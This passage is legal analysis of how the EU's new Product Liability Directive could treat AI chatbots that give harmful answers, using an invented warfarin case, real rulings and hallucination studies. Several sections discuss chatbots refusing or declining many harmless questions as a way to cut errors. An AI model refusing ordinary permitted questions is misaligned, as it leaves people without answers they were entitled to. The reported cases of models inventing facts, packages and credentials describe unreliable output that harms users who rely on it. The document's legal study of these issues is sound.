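In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), a case about implanted heart devices, the Court of Justice held that a product can be defective even though nobody had found a fault in the particular item. Hunton & Williams' *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015) gives the facts. In 2005 the manufacturer wrote to doctors that a component sealing its pacemakers might gradually degrade, which could drain the battery early and stop the device without warning. It advised them to consider replacing the pacemakers. A magnetic switch in some of its defibrillators could also stick and prevent a life-saving shock, so the manufacturer recommended switching off the magnetic function in those devices.

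German patients had their devices replaced, and their health insurers sued for the costs. The German Federal Court of Justice asked whether a pacemaker is defective if others in its product group have a significantly increased risk of failure, even though no one has detected a fault in the patient's own.

In March 2015, the judges held that a court may classify all products in a group or production series as defective if they have a potential defect. They reasoned that patients with these devices are particularly vulnerable and may expect a particularly high level of safety. According to the passages reproduced in Sanchez-Graells's *Don't skip a beat*, the lack of safety lay in the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". The judges also counted the cost of the replacement surgery as damage, provided the operation was necessary to overcome the defect.

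The legislators put a version of this rule into recital 30, under which a court need not require proof that a product is actually defective if it belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective". That looks stricter than the judgment, where a potential defect in the group was enough. It is unclear whether they meant to tighten the rule, since they said in recital 4 that they wanted to reflect the Court's recent case law.

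If someone injured by a chatbot relied on the pacemaker case, comparing the millions of conversations people have with one model to a series of pacemakers would not work well. Each pacemaker is a separate product, and some in a suspect series may have a good seal, but a conversation is not a product. Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot uses the same software, so if that version is defective, it is defective for all of them without any special rule about series.

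However, they would not all have a claim. In the pacemaker case, the patients suffered damage because only an operation could remove the risk. Someone who learns that her chatbot is unreliable about medicines can stop asking it about them. She has no damage to claim for unless she was hurt by following a dangerous answer it gave her.

The judgment is more useful as support for evidence about tendencies. Suppose an expert puts the warfarin question to the same version a thousand times and gets the dangerous answer thirty times. On the logic of *Boston Scientific*, the man could argue that those thirty answers reveal a potential defect in the product he used, without having to find the cause inside the model. The expert would have to test the version the man used, with the same settings, which may be difficult if the company changes them every few weeks. A tendency to get drug interactions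 wrong also would not prove anything about how the chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

The judgment's reach beyond medicine is also doubtful. The law firm Michelmores questions whether it applies outside healthcare, because the case concerned vulnerable patients, potentially catastrophic failures and a remedy that was itself dangerous. The firm notes, however, that some commentators would extend it. The headline of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Where a medical device has a potential defect* (2015), refers only to medical devices. Sanchez-Graells takes the principle to be that the threshold for liability falls as the potential harm rises. If that is right, a symptom checker or a companion bot for people in distress has more in common with a pacemaker than a general chatbot does.

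### If every model makes mistakes, is every model defective?

The main objection to this view is that it would make every language model on the market defective. Every model sometimes gives a dangerous answer, and on this view one such answer is enough. Liability for defective products would then become liability for all harm, which Wagner says plainly is not the law.

Hunton & Williams raised the same problem after the pacemaker judgment. The firm asked whether courts should treat a whole line of home thermostats as defective if a design flaw gives each one a 1% chance of measuring the temperature inaccurately. It complained that the Court had apparently found devices defective even though they had a better than 99% chance of working properly. The firm advises manufacturers and importers, so its alarm is unsurprising, but its question is fair. The problem is worse for a chatbot. If users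 ask it ten million questions about medicines and it answers 99.99% of them safely, it still gives a thousand unsafe answers.

Makers can also argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, cites a 1980 statement by the European Commission, made while the first Directive was being negotiated. The Commission said that nobody can expect a product to be free of risks that are generally known and inherent in its particular nature. Its example was the harm alcoholic drinks do to health.

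The comparison with alcohol is weaker than it looks, because drinkers know the risk they take with every glass, while chatbot users know only that some answers are wrong and cannot tell which, since the wrong ones sound like the rest. The standard is also what the public is *entitled* to expect, which is different from what it predicts. If frequent failure alone lowered the standard, the makers of the least reliable products would benefit most.

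The best reply to the main objection is that the behaviour reading applies to kinds of behaviour, and that it excludes most errors because they injure nobody, such as a wrong date for a battle. For errors that do injure people, a court would ask whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to make that kind of error. It could decide that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but not to expect it to catch a drug interaction that specialists discovered last month.

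If a behaviour counts as a defect, a supporter of this view has to accept that every model that sometimes behaves that way is defective in that respect. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a finding of defect under the Directive makes the manufacturer compensate the people the defect injures but does not ban the product. Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. A bottler would not escape liability by proving that only one bottle in a million explodes, or that no known process would prevent every explosion.

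Still, no one needs a benchmark to see that an exploding bottle is defective. The warfarin and ibuprofen case falls between the exploding bottle and the missed skin cancer. The interaction is well known, and a pharmacist who approved the combination would have made a serious mistake. But the man asked a general chatbot, and a judge deciding how reliable such a chatbot must be will look for a comparison, perhaps the pharmacist, the leaflet in the box or other chatbots. Even in the pacemaker case, the German court asked about an *increased* risk of failure, which presupposes a normal risk, and Article 7 does not say what the normal risk is for a chatbot.

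## The view that a defect must be shown by comparison

Under the comparison reading, the dangerous answer about ibuprofen is not enough to show a defect. The man in Munich also has to show that the chatbot falls short of some outside standard, such as a safer version its maker could have built. This helps companies because a model can occasionally give dangerous answers without being defective.

### Why expectations may not be enough

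In a 2017 article on self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, Wagner called the consumer expectations test empty. Courts can seldom know what people expected of a product before an accident, and afterwards people think the product should have prevented it. A judge also can't tell from the phrase "entitled to expect" how much safety is enough.

*Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) argues that if people are not entitled to maximum safety, a court has to settle on a lower level. To do that, it must know which precautions were available, what they cost and how far they would have reduced the risk. On this view, weighing costs against benefits determines how much safety the expectation test requires.

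For some defects, courts need only compare the product with the manufacturer's own specification. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, even if no amount of care would have prevented the crack. This comparison rarely works for a language model, because all its users share the same software and no specification lists the right reply to every prompt. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* similarly criticises the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law for treating a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended, an approach that suits an airbag with fixed physical triggers much better than AI software.

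Disputes about models will therefore mostly be about design. In *Product Liability for Defective AI*, Buiten (2023) proposes that courts determine an acceptable failure rate for autonomous AI and judge its design by a risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness. She wants strict liability for manufacturing defects, which users can do little to prevent, and a standard closer to negligence for design defects.

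Wagner thinks courts cannot avoid weighing risks and benefits under the existing EU definition of defect. Buiten reads the definition's expectation test as leaving this weighing out, and regrets that the European Commission did not add it when it proposed the new Directive. When no safer design exists, Wagner would have the court weigh the product's total benefits against the harm it does, while Buiten would look to regulation or a ban if the risk is unacceptable.

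Other scholars share the doubts about expectations without adopting Wagner's solution. The French law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti found the expectation test difficult to apply to AI in a 2019 chapter, *How Can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* But he also co-wrote the European Law Institute's 2026 paper, which takes no side on weighing. The Institute cites the German law professor Philipp Hacker's 2023 critique of the Commission's proposals for the idea that a system's ability to learn dangerous behaviour may itself be a defect. A court could find such a defect from the design alone, without an error rate. The Institute also refers to both men when warning that fast technical progress makes the safety threshold hard to set. An error rate that seems acceptable in 2027 may look poor in 2029.

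### What to compare the model with

The most common proposal is a **feasible safer design**. On Wagner's account, a product's design is defective if the manufacturer could have chosen an alternative whose gain in safety was worth more than its extra cost. For a chatbot, this can be written as

N × (p − q) × L > C

where N is the number of health conversations a year, p is the chance that one of them leads to an injury, q is the same chance under the safer design, L is the average loss per injury and C is the yearly cost of the change. The alternative might be an automatic check of drug names against a database of interactions before the chatbot replies. Wagner adds that judges should put themselves in the manufacturer's position at the time, because any accident looks more foreseeable once it has happened.

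**Other models on the market** are easier to use as a comparison, since a rival with fewer errors shows that fewer errors are possible. But the result depends on which rivals exist. If every company's model makes just as many errors about medicines, none of them is defective, and if one company sharply reduces its model's errors, all the others might suddenly become defective. A rival may also make fewer errors because it refuses too many questions. A chatbot that sends everyone to a pharmacist will almost never approve a dangerous combination of medicines, but it is little help to someone asking how to store cough syrup.

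When a chatbot stands in for a person, a natural comparison is a competent human doing the same task. In 2016 the German legal scholars Borges and Gomille proposed this standard for autonomous cars. A car would be defective if it failed to react as a careful driver would have in the same situation, for example by not recognising an obstacle.

Wagner rejects this. He argues that a car manufacturer programs a whole fleet rather than deciding what to do at each junction, so a court should judge the system as a whole. He keeps the human benchmark only to decide whether the technology may come onto the market at all. It may not if it causes more harm overall than human drivers do.

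The two versions of the human benchmark can lead to opposite results. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car, on autopilot, hit a white trailer that its sensors had not recognised in glaring sunlight. The driver could easily have seen it if he had been watching the road. The system did much worse than a careful driver would have in that situation, but over millions of kilometres it might still have been safer than human drivers.

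Wagner is right that companies design systems rather than single answers. But judging a machine by its average performance gives it an advantage that people don't get. A pharmacist who approves warfarin with ibuprofen can't defend herself by pointing to thirty years without a mistake.

The last test weighs the product's **total risks against its total benefits**. Wagner would use it when no safer design is technically possible. His example is medicines for serious illnesses, where German law makes the manufacturer liable only if the side effects go beyond what medical science considers acceptable. This is probably the most lenient test for a general chatbot, because its benefits are so varied. A court would have to decide whether help with tax forms and homework can offset a bleeding ulcer. The maker's case is weaker if only health conversations count.

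### One model under each yardstick

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Europeans have 30 million health conversations a year with a chatbot, and it gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000, or 300 a year. If one in ten of those answers leads to an injury, 30 people are hurt, with an average loss of €40,000. A rival model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 300,000 conversations, and pharmacists answering the same range of questions do so in 1 of every 20,000.

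Suppose also that the drug check would halve the chatbot's error rate and cost €300,000 a year to run. It would prevent 15 injuries, worth €600,000. Each year the chatbot also persuades 600 people with serious symptoms to see a doctor when they would otherwise have waited too long.

The man in Munich is one of the 30, and he sues.

| Yardstick | What the court compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | €600,000 of harm prevented for €300,000 | Defective |
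| Other models | Three times the rival's error rate | Suggests a defect, but cannot prove one alone |
| Humans, overall | One fifth of the pharmacists' error rate | Not defective |
| A human in the same conversation | A competent pharmacist would have warned him | Defective |
| Total risks and benefits | 30 people injured, 600 treated in time | Not defective |
| Behaviour reading | No comparison needed: it approved a well-known dangerous combination | Probably defective |

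Small changes to the assumptions can reverse some of these verdicts. For example, the drug check might also make the chatbot refuse 200,000 harmless questions a year. If a court values each wasted trip to the pharmacy at €2, the total cost of the check rises by €400,000 to €700,000. That is more than the €600,000 it saves, so the chatbot would no longer be defective. The Directive does not specify whether a court should count over-refusal as a cost or how to value it.

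The choice of conversations matters even more. The error rate of 1 in 100,000 covers questions about sunburn and vitamins as well as blood thinners. In the earlier example of an expert's test, the chatbot got the warfarin question wrong 30 times in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 such questions a year would account for all 300 dangerous answers. The chatbot may well be far worse than a pharmacist on these questions, although it is five times safer overall. The man will want the court to look at questions like his, while the company will prefer the average across all questions.

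Real figures would also be harder to obtain. Companies can count conversations, but they seldom learn who was injured afterwards, and nobody keeps a register of pharmacists' wrong answers. The comparison reading is meant to provide a more rational test than expectations, but the result will be imprecise if a court has to guess most of the inputs.

The behaviour reading avoids these calculations, but if the chatbot had missed an interaction that specialists dispute, that reading would help a judge less than the table would.

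### Newer and better models

Article 7(3) limits one of these comparisons. A product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" is already on the market or is placed there later. The 1985 Directive mentioned only later products. The new rule adds existing products and also covers updates and upgrades. According to recital 35, the rule is meant to preserve consumer choice and encourage innovation, and supplying an update does not in itself make the previous version defective.

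The rival's lower error rate therefore can't prove a defect by itself. Consumers may choose a cheaper or less capable product, and the law does not require every company to match the best one. But the word "sole" in Article 7(3) allows the rival to be used as evidence of something else. If the rival costs the same, refuses no more often and uses a drug check that anyone can license, it helps to prove that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable price. The missing check would then be the reason for finding a defect. Reading Article 7(3) as a ban on such evidence would be hard to reconcile with the open list of circumstances in Article 7(2).

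The date of the comparison also matters. For a toaster, it is the day the product reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after that day, Article 7(2)(e) moves the date to when the product leaves its control. Wagner sees this as the same forward-looking test applied at a later time. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers never gives up control, so a court could probably consider what was achievable up to the conversation that caused the injury.

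Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027, a safer rival appears in March 2028 and the man asks his question that November. The company may be unable to dismiss the rival as a later invention, since it had eight months to learn from the rival. Its position would be worse if it had released a safer version of its own in March and kept the old one running for some customers. The update would show that the company knew how to make a safer version, though it would not prove that the old one was defective.

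### How national courts have used the 1985 Directive

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has gone furthest towards the comparison reading. In June 2009 it ruled on a driver's claim that his car's airbags had gone off by mistake and injured him. According to Wagner, the court accepted risk-utility weighing in principle. Judges should weigh the importance of the threatened interest and the likelihood of harm against the cost of possible safety measures and their effect on sales. The more serious and probable the injury, the more the manufacturer must spend to prevent it. If no technology can avoid the danger, the court must ask whether the product's benefits justify selling it.

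The judges did not require an exact calculation in euros. Because they took the importance of the interest into account, a German court might accept the drug check even if it cost slightly more than the injuries it prevented. The ruling also was not based on a comparison with average human performance, so the chatbot's maker could not rely on it to argue that outperforming the pharmacists is enough.

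England's High Court leaned towards the German position in *Wilkes v DePuy*, a 2016 case about a hip implant, decided while EU law still applied there. The French Court of Cassation rejected that position. According to Wagner, who cites judgments from 2012 and 2013, the court refused to weigh risks against benefits when deciding whether a medicine was defective. Under that approach, a French patient could win even if the medicine did far more good than harm overall.

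All three courts applied the same Directive, and the Court of Justice has not settled their disagreement. The legislators did not settle it in 2024 either. They kept the reference to the safety a person is entitled to expect and did not adopt the American division into manufacturing, design and warning defects. Until the Court rules, a claimant in Munich may have to propose a safer design even though a claimant in Lyon would not.

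Wagner argues that the legislators behind the new Directive defined defects from the position of a manufacturer making decisions in advance, and so accepted weighing costs and benefits. He relies on the provisions requiring courts to consider foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of other products and the date on which the manufacturer lost control. He also relies on the rule about better products.

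They do show that courts should avoid hindsight, but a court can judge a product by what was foreseeable without asking what it would have cost to improve it. Article 7(2) does not expressly mention the cost of precautions or the availability of a safer design, though a court can probably consider both. The text gives much less support for a rule that a claimant *must* prove a better alternative.

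### Does comparison bring negligence back?

The main objection to the comparison reading is that it reintroduces the question of fault. Asking whether a company should have added a drug check sounds much like asking whether it took reasonable care, and product liability developed partly to get away from that question. In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (2023), Borghetti describes how European lawyers in the 1960s still handled injuries from products under the ordinary rules of contract and tort, which were often based on fault, while a strong movement among scholars called for strict liability.

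Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official responsible for drafting the 1985 Directive, would have agreed with the objection. He saw product liability as a form of insurance. The manufacturer compensates the victim, insures itself and passes the premiums on to all its customers through the price. If that is the purpose, the cost of preventing the injury shouldn't matter. He also argued that most European cases concerned manufacturing defects, where liability is plainly strict. Wagner replies that most cases no longer do, because quality control has made such defects rare. Manufacturing defects were never the main kind of defect in language models.

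Wagner largely accepts the description but doesn't think it is an objection. He writes that the notion of defect "incorporates the better part of the negligence analysis". In his account, industry accepted the label of strict liability in 1985 in return for a definition of defect and a set of defences that left room for much of the old negligence reasoning. Recital 2 of the new Directive keeps that label, but Wagner thinks a recital can't determine how the articles work.

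Supporters of the comparison reading can also answer that liability under it doesn't depend on conduct. Importers and app companies are liable for a bad design even if they had no part in it. If a developer searched carefully for a better safety check but missed one that existed, the product would still be defective because the better design was available. The developer would have to rely on the development-risk defence.

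The advantage of liability without fault over negligence depends on the defendant. It is large against importers and app companies but may be small against the model's developer. Wagner himself reports that German courts apply the same standard to design defects in product liability and in ordinary tort law, and that the absence of fault almost never helps a manufacturer once the court has found a defect. A claimant who must prove a safer design against the developer therefore gains less from liability without fault than the name suggests.

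The readings also differ over who pays for injuries that no reasonable precaution would prevent. In the invented example, 15 people a year would still be hurt after the company added the drug check. Under the comparison reading, they would probably get no compensation. Wagner defended this result for cars in a 2017 article, arguing that buyers suffer no injustice if the manufacturer has properly informed them of the remaining risks. Under the behaviour reading, the company would have to compensate those whose injuries came from an error the public need not accept. Even if that were all 15, compensation would come to €600,000 a year, or two cents per health conversation, which Taschner would have added to the price.

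## Hallucination: false statements that lead to injury

Suppose the chatbot told the man in Munich that a clinical trial had found warfarin and ibuprofen safe together, and no such trial exists. The exclusion reading is weak here because the newspaper in *Krone* passed on advice that a person had written, whereas the model itself generated the sentence about the trial. The company would do better to argue that the sentence doesn't make its chatbot defective. Under the behaviour reading, that depends on whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to make this kind of false statement. Under the comparison reading, it depends on how often the chatbot makes such statements and what it would have cost to prevent them.

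### False statements that can lead to a claim

A false statement has to cause damage on the Directive's list before a defect matters. The table gives some invented examples.

| What the chatbot wrongly says | Likely harm | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| A toddler can take an adult dose of a painkiller | Poisoning | Yes |
| Home-canned beans are safe without pressure cooking | Botulism | Yes |
| A tourniquet can stay on overnight | Loss of a limb | Yes |
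| A boiler runs safely without its pressure valve | Injury, damage to the house | Yes |
| A command only clears temporary files | Deleted photographs | Yes, unless the owner also uses them for work |
| A court ruling supports a tenant's case | A lost lawsuit | No |
| The state guarantees a risky fund | Lost savings | No |
| A neighbour has a conviction for fraud | A damaged reputation | Only if it leads to a covered harm, such as a certified psychological injury |

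The type of falsehood matters less than what the reader is likely to do next. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of language models in medicine, lists wrong doses, made-up diseases, unsuitable treatments and invented research citations among the forms of medical hallucination. An invented citation in a student's essay injures nobody, but in the warfarin case one could persuade the man to take the tablets.

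Code written by an AI system can also cause the kinds of damage that EU product liability law covers. The European Law Institute mentions firmware, the software built into a device. If a user asks an AI system to write firmware and the firmware ruins the device, the loss counts as such damage unless the owner used the device only for work.

Invented software packages are a less obvious danger. Programmers build on ready-made packages that they download by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The download usually fails, but a criminal can register the invented name and put malware behind it, and the next person who follows the recommendation installs it. If the malware wipes her family photographs, the model's maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal, because Article 13(1) rules this out when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.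 She would still have to prove that the model was defective.

### How often current models hallucinate

Published rates for models from 2025 and 2026 run from zero to more than 80%, mainly because the tasks have so little in common.

The most encouraging results come from *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models on Japanese-language conversations about stroke care. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 produced nine answers with hallucinations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three and OpenAI's GPT-5 two. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 produced none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one.

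The same evaluation counted critical mistakes separately, and a high count of one did not mean a high count of the other. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated nine times but made no critical mistakes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one critical mistake without hallucinating. A model's hallucination rate may therefore be the wrong figure for a claimant to rely on.

Models did much worse at reading prescriptions. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which used Indian outpatient prescriptions, GPT-5.6 invented an average of 2.95 entries per run, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.06 and Claude Opus 5 3.69. Not all of these concerned medicines, but for GPT-5.6 about one per run did. A common error was to get a medicine's generic name wrong. The prescriptions do not give this name, so the model has to infer it. If someone photographs a prescription and asks whether the medicine is safe with ibuprofen, the chatbot might check the wrong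 drug, and the person could be injured.

The highest hallucination rates are for chest X-rays. *HalluCXR* (2026) covered 15,408 records and found hallucinations in 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs, depending on the model, with GPT-5.1 at 71.1%. Between 36.4% and 80.2% of outputs had at least one hallucination with direct clinical impact. Interpreting X-rays is specialist work, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models hallucinate on questions about common drugs.

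Even on one task, how models rank can depend on what researchers count. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) looked for invented software packages in about 40,000 answers from each of five models. Of the packages GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, 5.02% were invented, the highest share of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.63%. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers containing an invented package, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. In a defect claim, its maker would therefore quote the 2.15% figure rather than the 5.02% a claimant would use. The best of these models did about as well as the best model of 2024, so progress was also slower here than in the stroke test.

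The man in Munich would need an error rate for questions like his, from the version he used. A perfect score on a related test would not settle the case for either side. If a model answers 300 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. With millions of users, that could mean thousands of dangerous answers. But if several companies' models pass a test that the defendant's model fails, that helps show, under the comparison reading, that a safer design was feasible.

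### Why models guess, and whether they have to

The best-known explanation of hallucination comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to each of the two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a huge collection of text. The researchers compare writing true statements with a simpler task, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. If a model cannot tell the two apart when sorting, it will also produce errors when writing. They prove that

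error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the sorting error is the share of statements it would put in the wrong group. V/E is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small for a question like a birthday, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the text it learned from, and is usually small after pretraining. When both terms are small, a model that would sort 10% of statements wrongly will get at least about 20% of what it writes wrong.

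Language models get some kinds of facts wrong much more often than others. They learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model has little to go on if the date appears only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. They add that large models rarely get facts wrong when those facts appear often.

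Many patient leaflets, textbooks and pharmacy websites describe the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, so a company could not easily blame a wrong answer about it on the difficulty of learning rare facts. That argument would be stronger for an interaction described in only one case report.

The second stage is meant to correct such errors, but the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed use this kind of scoring.

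Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and deduct points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure of its answer would average 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 by giving it, so it scores better by responding "I don't know", which earns zero.

Some researchers think that no model can avoid hallucinating entirely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that some minimum rate of hallucination is unavoidable, though it agrees that the way models are scored and trained makes the problem worse. But Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for models that have just been pretrained. As a counterexample, they describe a system that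 looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

Such a system would be a poor chatbot, but the example is enough for the legal point. A proof about all possible inputs doesn't show that a company's model must get a well-known drug interaction wrong. When the model lacks the knowledge, the company can train it to decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, which makes such training more practical.

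However, avoiding errors by declining to answer can leave users without answers to many questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini almost always answered, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. It gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, but declined to answer the other 52% of the questions.

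Under the comparison reading, a claimant needs this kind of evidence. The company could require high confidence only for answers about doses and drug combinations, where a wrong answer does the most harm, so its chatbot would not have to decline half of all questions. The court would then weigh the injuries this requirement prevents against the harmless questions the chatbot would decline.

A claimant could also quote OpenAI's statement that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", and the company's lawyers could reply that the same article calls hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models. Under the behaviour reading, neither quotation matters much, because the claimant does not have to show that the maker could have prevented the answer.

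### The man who replaced table salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes a poisoning that followed a conversation with ChatGPT. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for his health and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

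Bromide is toxic in large amounts. The patient's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. During his first day in hospital he saw and heard things that were not there and tried to escape. Doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold, and he recovered over three weeks.

If this had happened in the EU, the 1985 rules would apply, because the version he used was on the market long before December 2026. But suppose it happens in Munich in 2027 with a newly released chatbot. The chatbot is software and it generated the answer, so in the European Law Institute's view it is a product. The damage is also clear. The man was physically poisoned, and his psychosis would meet even the strict test for psychological harm, since doctors diagnosed it and treated it with an antipsychotic drug.

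It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot was defective, because only the patient saw what it wrote. Based on the timing, the doctors think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

He told the doctors he had read that chloride can be swapped for bromide. They think what he read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If he asked a general chemistry question and the chatbot correctly answered about cleaning products, it did not hallucinate, and he would have to argue that a true answer was unsafe because the chatbot never asked what he wanted the bromide for. If he asked what to put on his food and the chatbot suggested bromide, the answer was false and dangerous, and a court using the behaviour reading would probably find a defect quickly.

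The second version would also be strong under the comparison reading, which measures the chatbot against a competent human in the same conversation. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute, so a court would probably find a defect. But this reasoning holds only if the chatbot had some sign that the question was about food.

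The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's account more plausible, but it is weak proof of a defect, because the doctors may not have tested the version he used and their question may have differed from his.

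Even if he proved a defect, a court could reduce his compensation for his own fault, because he had studied nutrition in college and described the diet as a personal experiment. The parties might also dispute whether his decision to eat the bromide breaks the causal link.

### What a disclaimer can do

When journalists asked OpenAI about the case, the company referred them to its terms. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the terms say that the service is not for diagnosing or treating illness and that users should not rely on its output as their only source of information.

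Such terms have no effect as a contractual limit on an injured person's claim under the Directive. They could still matter as information about the product, because Article 7(2)(a) requires courts to consider how the maker presents the product, including its labelling and instructions for use. But under recital 31, warnings cannot make an "otherwise defective" product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

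The two provisions are in some tension. If a warning lowers the safety people may expect, the product might not be "otherwise defective", and the recital would have nothing to apply to. The legislators did not explain how to avoid this circularity.

A sensible test is whether the warning lets people use the product safely. The instruction on bleach not to mix it with acid passes, because anyone who follows it avoids the danger. The warning "can make mistakes" under a chat window does not identify which answers are wrong. To follow it, the man in Munich would have to check every answer about medicines, and if he could easily do that, he would have little need for the chatbot. The warning may help the company when the question is obscure, since the public probably expects less reliability there anyway, but it should count for little when the chatbot approves a combination of medicines that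 any pharmacist would reject.

By contrast, if the chatbot's answer itself warns that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners, the man gets that fact when he needs it. Such a warning also changes what the software does in use, so it counts under the behaviour reading as well. A company gets much less credit for adding the same advice to see a doctor to every health answer, since users soon stop reading it.

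Marketing can cancel out a disclaimer. A company that advertises its chatbot as a health companion or an expert adviser invites people to rely on its answers, so a disclaimer against relying on them contradicts the advertising. The more specific the promise, the less a general disclaimer should lower expectations.

It also matters who the product is for. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, under which users are to verify its information and use "independent professional judgment" when deciding about a patient. That instruction is reasonable for doctors, who have the training to follow it, but patients given the same instruction in an app would lack the judgment it requires.

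### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Consumer law can require disclaimers about hallucinations, even though they have little effect under the Directive. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the alleged failure could have been an unfair commercial practice under the Italian Consumer Code.

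The authority announced on 5 January 2026 that it had closed the case in return for binding commitments, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reports. In a press release on 30 April, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) described the outcome alongside similar cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. It made no finding of infringement in any of them. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and clearer information for people who have not yet signed up. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms, which it had published only in English, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*.

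DeepSeek promised to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. A company could cite this in a product liability case to show that the public is not entitled to expect a chatbot that never hallucinates. But a claimant only has to show that the public is entitled to expect the chatbot not to make the error that injured him.

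The commitments also would not protect DeepSeek if one of its chatbots recommended a dangerous dose to someone. Article 11(1)(d) gives makers a defence when a defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but Italian consumer law does not require chatbots to recommend wrong doses. The authority looked at whether users knew about the risk and did not decide how much risk was acceptable.

### The Hamm chatbot ruling

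On 12 May 2026, in the case about two cosmetic doctors and their website's chatbot, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany rejected an argument companies often make, that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. The court usually hears appeals, but it heard this case at first instance because German law sends injunction claims by consumer associations directly to higher regional courts.

The judgment, which the claimant Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, sets out the facts. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in later answers gave them two more specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist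 training.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own web pages and questions and answers, and that these contained no false claims about the two men. The judges held that the answers were still the company's own conduct because the company operated the chatbot and could influence its answers. After the association complained, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers with an instruction to the model and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The judges concluded that it could have done this before launch, since patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications.

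In response to the argument that users know chatbots make mistakes, the judges found that general experience does not show that people treat a chatbot's answers as unreliable until they have checked them. They wrote that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because people generally think machines make fewer errors than humans. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if its customers distrusted it.

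This reasoning could help a claimant under the Directive because it suggests that German judges may not accept low expectations of chatbots as common knowledge. The filter also resembles the cheap, safer design that a claimant would have to prove under the comparison reading.

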